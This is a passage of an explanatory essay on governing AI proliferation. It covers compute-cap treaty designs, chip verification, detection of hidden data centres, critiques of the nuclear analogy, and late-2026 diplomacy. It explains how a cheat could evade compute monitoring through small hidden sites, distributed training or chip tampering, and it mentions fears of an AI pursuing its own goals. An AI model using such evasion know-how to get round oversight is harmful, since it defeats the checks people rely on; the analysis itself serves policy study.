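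The rise began at about the time GLM-5.3 came out, but the timing is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 caused it. Closed models also contributed, through resold access. The report is better evidence about who uses such tools. Unlike nuclear weapons, which have never spread to ordinary criminals, the hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted in April was at least partly available to them by the autumn.

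Defenders can use open models as well. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The weak point in this argument is that hospitals can't adapt as fast as criminal gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

### Two companies, one kind of secret

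On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies told the US government before the announcement. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they won't publish their methods.

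Withholding the methods was reasonable, but the companies faced a version of Szilard's dilemma, because they had to give people a reason to change their systems without explaining the danger. Every capable research group learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The announcement also narrowed the search, because the new standards are meant to replace a fairly short list of older methods.

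Cryptographers have often rediscovered one another's secrets. Clifford Cocks invented RSA encryption in 1973 at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, which kept it secret. Three MIT researchers reinvented it in 1977 and published it. In 1974 IBM engineers found a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same technique in 1990. The two secrets lasted 4 and 16 years, at a time when very few people were looking for such techniques.

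Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries within months of each other. If two companies with similar models can do that, a third probably can too, and their statement points out that American laboratories aren't the only ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five other groups each have a 30% chance of finding the weaknesses in the next year. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five fail is:

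0.7^5 ≈ 17%

The real odds could be better or worse. The two companies haven't said they found the same weaknesses, and nobody knows how many others have searched and found nothing. But the groups' chances aren't really independent, because they use similar models and read the same papers, so if one can find the weaknesses, the others probably can too.

The secret may not need to last long. If open models match these unreleased ones in about a year, as the longer estimates of the lag suggest, anyone will be able to look for the weaknesses by late 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of that year. Much of the world will be slower, since earlier American plans gave government agencies until 2035. If the weaknesses let someone read encrypted messages, switching later won't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded.

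## Could states build a nuclear-style regime for AI?

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. Most proposed AI treaties would therefore apply earlier, while a developer still needs thousands of chips. Like nuclear safeguards, they would count a scarce input rather than judge intentions. The proposals differ widely in how much of that input they would allow.

### Four designs

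*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the closest copy of the nuclear system. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for the largest training runs, check that members follow them and help members benefit from AI, much as the IAEA promotes and inspects nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of leading AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

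Developers would notify their governments of training runs above about 10^26 operations, a threshold that would rise over time. Sellers would record each chip and its owner in a registry, and Belfield thinks a basic version would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. National regulators would do most of the checking at first, and the agency might later send inspectors to the biggest data centres. A country that refused could keep the chips it had, but they would be out of date within a few years.

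*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that would let governments stop large training runs. Each chip would come with a licence for a fixed number of operations. After using them up, it would shut down or slow drastically until an authority issued a new licence. Governments would also limit how many chips factories make, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Auditors would compare a global chip registry with factory logs and customs records. Violators could lose their licences, their supply of chipmaking parts and their right to export.

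*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) proposes a hard cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation that goes into a model's output. Because extra computing power while a model runs can also make it more capable, the paper adds a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed.

Aguirre, a physicist, would enforce the caps more through chips than through inspectors. Many chips already contain security hardware similar to what lets people lock a stolen phone. A chipmaker could use it to confirm where a chip is, limit which other chips it connects to, or withhold permission to run. If a state ignored the caps, its chips might stop working.

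The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition. A state that stayed out would face export controls and sanctions, and if it kept working towards superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the work.

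| Design | Limit | Who checks | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | No fixed ban, but scrutiny above 10^26 operations | National regulators, then an international agency | It can't import leading chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | A licensing authority and auditors | It loses licences and supplies, and faces sanctions |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations, and 10^20 a second | Mostly chipmakers, through the chips | Its chips may stop working |
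| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | Inspectors in data centres, plus intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. By the formula in the earlier chip example, 1,000 H100s would take 39 days to reach the lowest, 10^24 operations, and 107 years to reach the highest, 10^27. Aguirre set the cap above any model that existed at the time, to stop a future runaway. Scher and colleagues set theirs at about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous and they think a mistake could be fatal. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, used about four times their limit. Their draft would let people keep using such models but ban training another that size.

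### Checking what states declare

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 technical measures by how close they are to working.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visiting data centres, metering their electricity, reading cloud companies' billing records |
| Needs engineering | A chip registry, timing signals to locate chips, checking cloud customers' identities |
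| Needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proofs of what a developer trained, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large training run only if several governments approve |

Ansari finds that the measures an international treaty would need most tend to be the least developed. The main exception is in-person inspection, the oldest method.

Inspectors can check declared chips quite cheaply if each one has a serial number. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and has secretly sent 5,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

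1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Nvidia at first couldn't find 37% of the chips at Megaspeed. Checking five chips at random would have had a 90% chance of revealing that some were missing, assuming the owner couldn't swap serial numbers or bring the missing chips back in time for the visit.

An inspector can't tell what a chip has been used for by looking at it. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But that figure comes from tests in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer trying to disguise a training run.

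Counts recorded by the chip itself would be better evidence. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. One proposed design would seal each AI chip in a box with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone opened the box, the processor would wipe its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough of the world's chips.

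If chipmakers had started in April 2026, the new chips would therefore have been in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough for governments to require such features until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Both ranges are rough, but they leave little or no time to spare.

Another idea is for developers to prove what they trained by saving copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used in each interval. An inspector could then pick one interval, rerun it on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the weights come out the same. This would show that the declared run took place, without the inspector having to repeat all of it. Researchers haven't yet shown that the method is secure against a clever cheat, or that it's affordable for the largest models.

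A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat any of these devices on a single chip by opening it up and altering the circuits. Doing that to thousands of chips would be far too expensive, so Ansari argues the hardware only has to leave evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does. A weakness a state secretly added at the factory would be more serious, because every chip would have it.

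Governments could start practising for a treaty now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that enforcing export controls would also test methods for a later treaty. One method it suggests is asking buyers to return particular chips at short notice. A buyer who had smuggled them to another country would struggle to comply.

### Finding what states hide

All of this concerns chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals and concluded that a treaty would be most likely to fail at finding hidden data centres.

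A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four.

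Comparing these sizes with the proposed limits shows which limits anyone could verify:

| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless the owner conceals it | 4 days | 13 months |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary building | 39 days | Nearly 11 years |
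| 100 | Fits in a container | 13 months | 107 years |

To break a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a cheat would need a site that satellites have a good chance of finding. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent more but be harder to verify, because a cheat could break it in six weeks at a site the size of a small hospital.

Scher and colleagues would supplement satellites with sales records, electricity data, interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Sales records are a good start, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

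The problem also gets worse every year as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual saving that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The site needed would shrink from one that satellites can find to one that would nearly fit in a container. A treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but inspectors would then have to look for much smaller sites among many more buildings.

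This is why Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect anyone who reported secret work. But AI agents already do some of this research. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI could do much of it, governments would have to control who runs existing models as well as who trains new ones. That would require far more intrusive checks.

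Cheats may not even need to keep their computers at a single site. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one project the computers had to exchange results only once every 38 minutes. Those models are tiny compared with Kimi K3, and it isn't clear that the method would work for the largest ones.

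### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Some critics think nuclear controls are the wrong model for AI. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in 2023 that AI is too intangible for checks like the IAEA's, because inspectors can't weigh software the way they weigh uranium.

Belfield replies that this is true of a trained model but not of training it, which takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. If past trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could use chips equivalent to tens of millions of H100s and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. This is a good answer for the most advanced models, but it doesn't address models that have already spread. Belfield also says the case for all these institutions would be much weaker if developers stopped needing ever more computing power.

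An article in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, made a broader case in June 2025, based on three differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

The first is generality. AI has uses in nearly every industry, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one, so restricting AI sacrifices far more. Supporters of a treaty reply that they would restrict only the largest general models. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold need very little computing, and Aguirre thinks people could get most of what they want from AI without building anything near the caps. He admits that the caps would delay some medical advances. The loss would be small at first under Aguirre's cap, which no model had reached, and much larger under one that most leading developers passed years ago.

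Excludability is a harder problem for supporters. A country can keep its uranium from others, but it can't easily keep software from anyone who has a copy. All four designs concentrate on chips because chips are excludable, but this means the regime has to work before training starts, whereas the IAEA can still look for stolen uranium years after the theft.

The article's last point is that a slightly better AI model is slightly more useful, so no natural line separates having the technology from not having it. One reply is that states have drawn workable lines through gradual processes before, as with uranium enrichment. The 2015 agreement with Iran set an enrichment limit of 3.67%, which had no special physical meaning but gave inspectors something definite to measure. A cap of 10^26 operations could serve the same purpose for AI.

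The critics are still right that small violations would be more tempting under an AI treaty. A country that enriches uranium to 5% instead of 3.67% gains no weapon, so it has little reason to cheat unless it intends to go much further. But a company that trains a model 30% over the cap may gain customers immediately. An AI treaty would therefore face constant small violations by developers who don't want a superintelligence.

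Belfield also considers the objection that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1957 they agreed about the bomb's dangers. He answers that testing each new generation of models will supply the evidence. It might, but test results are less persuasive than the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which preceded the nuclear agreement.

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons questioned the nuclear framing in September 2026. A frame can mislead people even if every comparison within it is accurate, because it affects which solutions they think of. Anyone who starts from the bomb will probably think of a single treaty, a central agency and a few great powers. Someone who starts from banking might instead think of the system Ansari describes, in which governments agree on common rules against money laundering, apply them through their own banks and review one another's performance,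 without a formal treaty. Cloud companies could check their customers as banks do. Others have proposed a body modelled on the one for civil aviation. It would certify countries and leave each to inspect its own companies.

The best defence of comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that the comparison can be useful even if the two aren't much alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use that history for its vocabulary, for warnings about what fails, or to show that governments have seriously considered ambitious ideas before. Even learning that a nuclear policy clearly wouldn't work for AI is useful, and that requires making the comparison.

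In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one study that Hatz reviews, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same could happen to any AI agreement that freezes one country's lead. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is open to this objection because the countries that make the chips would decide who may buy them.

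Hatz's argument justifies studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that a copy of the IAEA would work, so many of the critics could accept the argument without changing their minds.

### Accepting the spread and preparing for it

If governments can't stop capable AI from spreading, they could make society more resilient to it by fixing software faster, screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and making sure people can still run power grids and hospitals when computers fail. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think limits on who may have AI would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. Resilience also helps against dangers unrelated to AI. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person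 or a model wrote it.

This approach doesn't require inspectors, an agreement with China or a guess about which training run will prove dangerous. A country can start on its own and benefit even if no other country acts.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, likely including biological weapons, will always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers will probably have better tools for a time. They also expect superintelligence to produce new kinds of attack that nobody can prepare for because nobody has thought of them.

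Their first two points are convincing for only some dangers. The owners of a computer network can repair it within days of learning about a flaw, but it takes months to vaccinate a population. In many cases restriction and resilience also work better together. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was useful because software maintainers spent it finding and fixing flaws.

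Their third point depends on which threat someone has in mind. Better locks and vaccines protect against people who misuse AI. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about an AI system that pursues its own goals and plans better than the people defending themselves. If that is a serious possibility, resilience is a poor substitute for not building the system. Readers who find it far-fetched will see much less reason to accept the burdens of a treaty.

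### Who would control the switch?

A regime strong enough to stop dangerous AI would give someone a lot of power. Today a handful of companies control the best models. If those models were restricted to governments, citizens and smaller countries might end up worse off, because governments already have police and armies and might also gain surveillance and hacking tools that work around the clock.

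The four designs differ in how much they risk this. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, nobody, including governments, could build a more powerful model. But governments would monitor AI researchers and know where nearly every large group of AI chips was. By contrast, Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and leading companies might eventually build the most advanced models together. Belfield thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than separate efforts by companies or single states, but countries outside the project would have to trust that it was.

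Scher and colleagues argue that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny than the treaty does, because if one company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. That comparison is reasonable for anyone who expects such a system soon, but the treaty's monitoring powers are the more immediate danger for someone who expects AI to improve gradually among many competitors.

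Control over chips raises a similar problem between countries, because a remote off-switch in every chip would let whoever held the key shut down another country's data centres, perhaps in the middle of an unrelated dispute. The IAEA has no such power over the reactors it reports on. Ansari expects many states to find such a switch unacceptable if a single government controls it. Engineers have suggested chips that need approval from a majority of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details, such as what happens if one of those governments doesn't answer.

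Countries could come to resent an AI regime even without an off-switch. Many countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats its members unequally. Belfield expects big chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object to similar treatment. Most countries have few AI chips or none, so they would have little say in how a chip-based regime worked.

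### Guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Diplomacy in late 2026 is a long way from any of these designs. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. She also reports that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the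 talks.

A channel for incidents is useful. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, before they had agreed to limit any weapons, and it reduced the risk that a misunderstanding would start a war. But inspectors would have nothing to count under either a hotline or a promise of human control.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The list includes no limits on chips or training. Belfield's plan also starts with shared standards and testing, so the compact could become a first step towards an agency, but it could just as easily remain a list of principles.

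Trade pressure might get reluctant governments to go further. Scher and colleagues propose offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and reserving economic sanctions for governments that still refuse. The nuclear record suggests that such pressure works on countries that depend on whoever applies it, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

China doesn't depend on the United States in that way, and its government already discourages companies from relying on American chips. Ansari cites a mathematical model in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival builds its own industry faster. Threatening to withhold chips is also an awkward way to begin negotiating with a government that suspects the real aim is to hold it back. Offering to relax the controls in return for inspections might be more attractive, though the offer would be worth less to China each year as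 Chinese chips improved.

Other countries could in theory put pressure on the United States and China. American AI companies can't get their best chips without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and, for much of the memory, South Korean suppliers. If those three governments sold only to countries that accepted inspections, Washington would have to take the demand seriously. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so none of them is likely to try. Trade pressure therefore seems more likely to bring smaller countries into a deal between the two powers than to produce that deal.

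A regime for AI would depend on the governments of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years unless the two governments enforced the pause worldwide.

The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted West Germany to have its own bomb, and the treaty let both keep their weapons. The United States and China may have a similar shared interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. They have not acted on it so far. Chinese companies continue to publish the weights of powerful models, and the American government has decided not to ban open models.

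A cap on training would require much more of them. Under the stricter designs, each would have to stop improving a technology that it thinks is essential to its economy and its army, and trust that the other had stopped too. The better precedent is the arms control of the 1970s, when the superpowers limited their own missiles. Moscow had refused to allow inspectors on its territory, so the agreements covered things that satellites could count. Satellites can also count large data centres, but inspectors would have to go inside them, because a data centre, unlike a single-purpose missile silo, can train a banned model one month and answer customers' questions the next.
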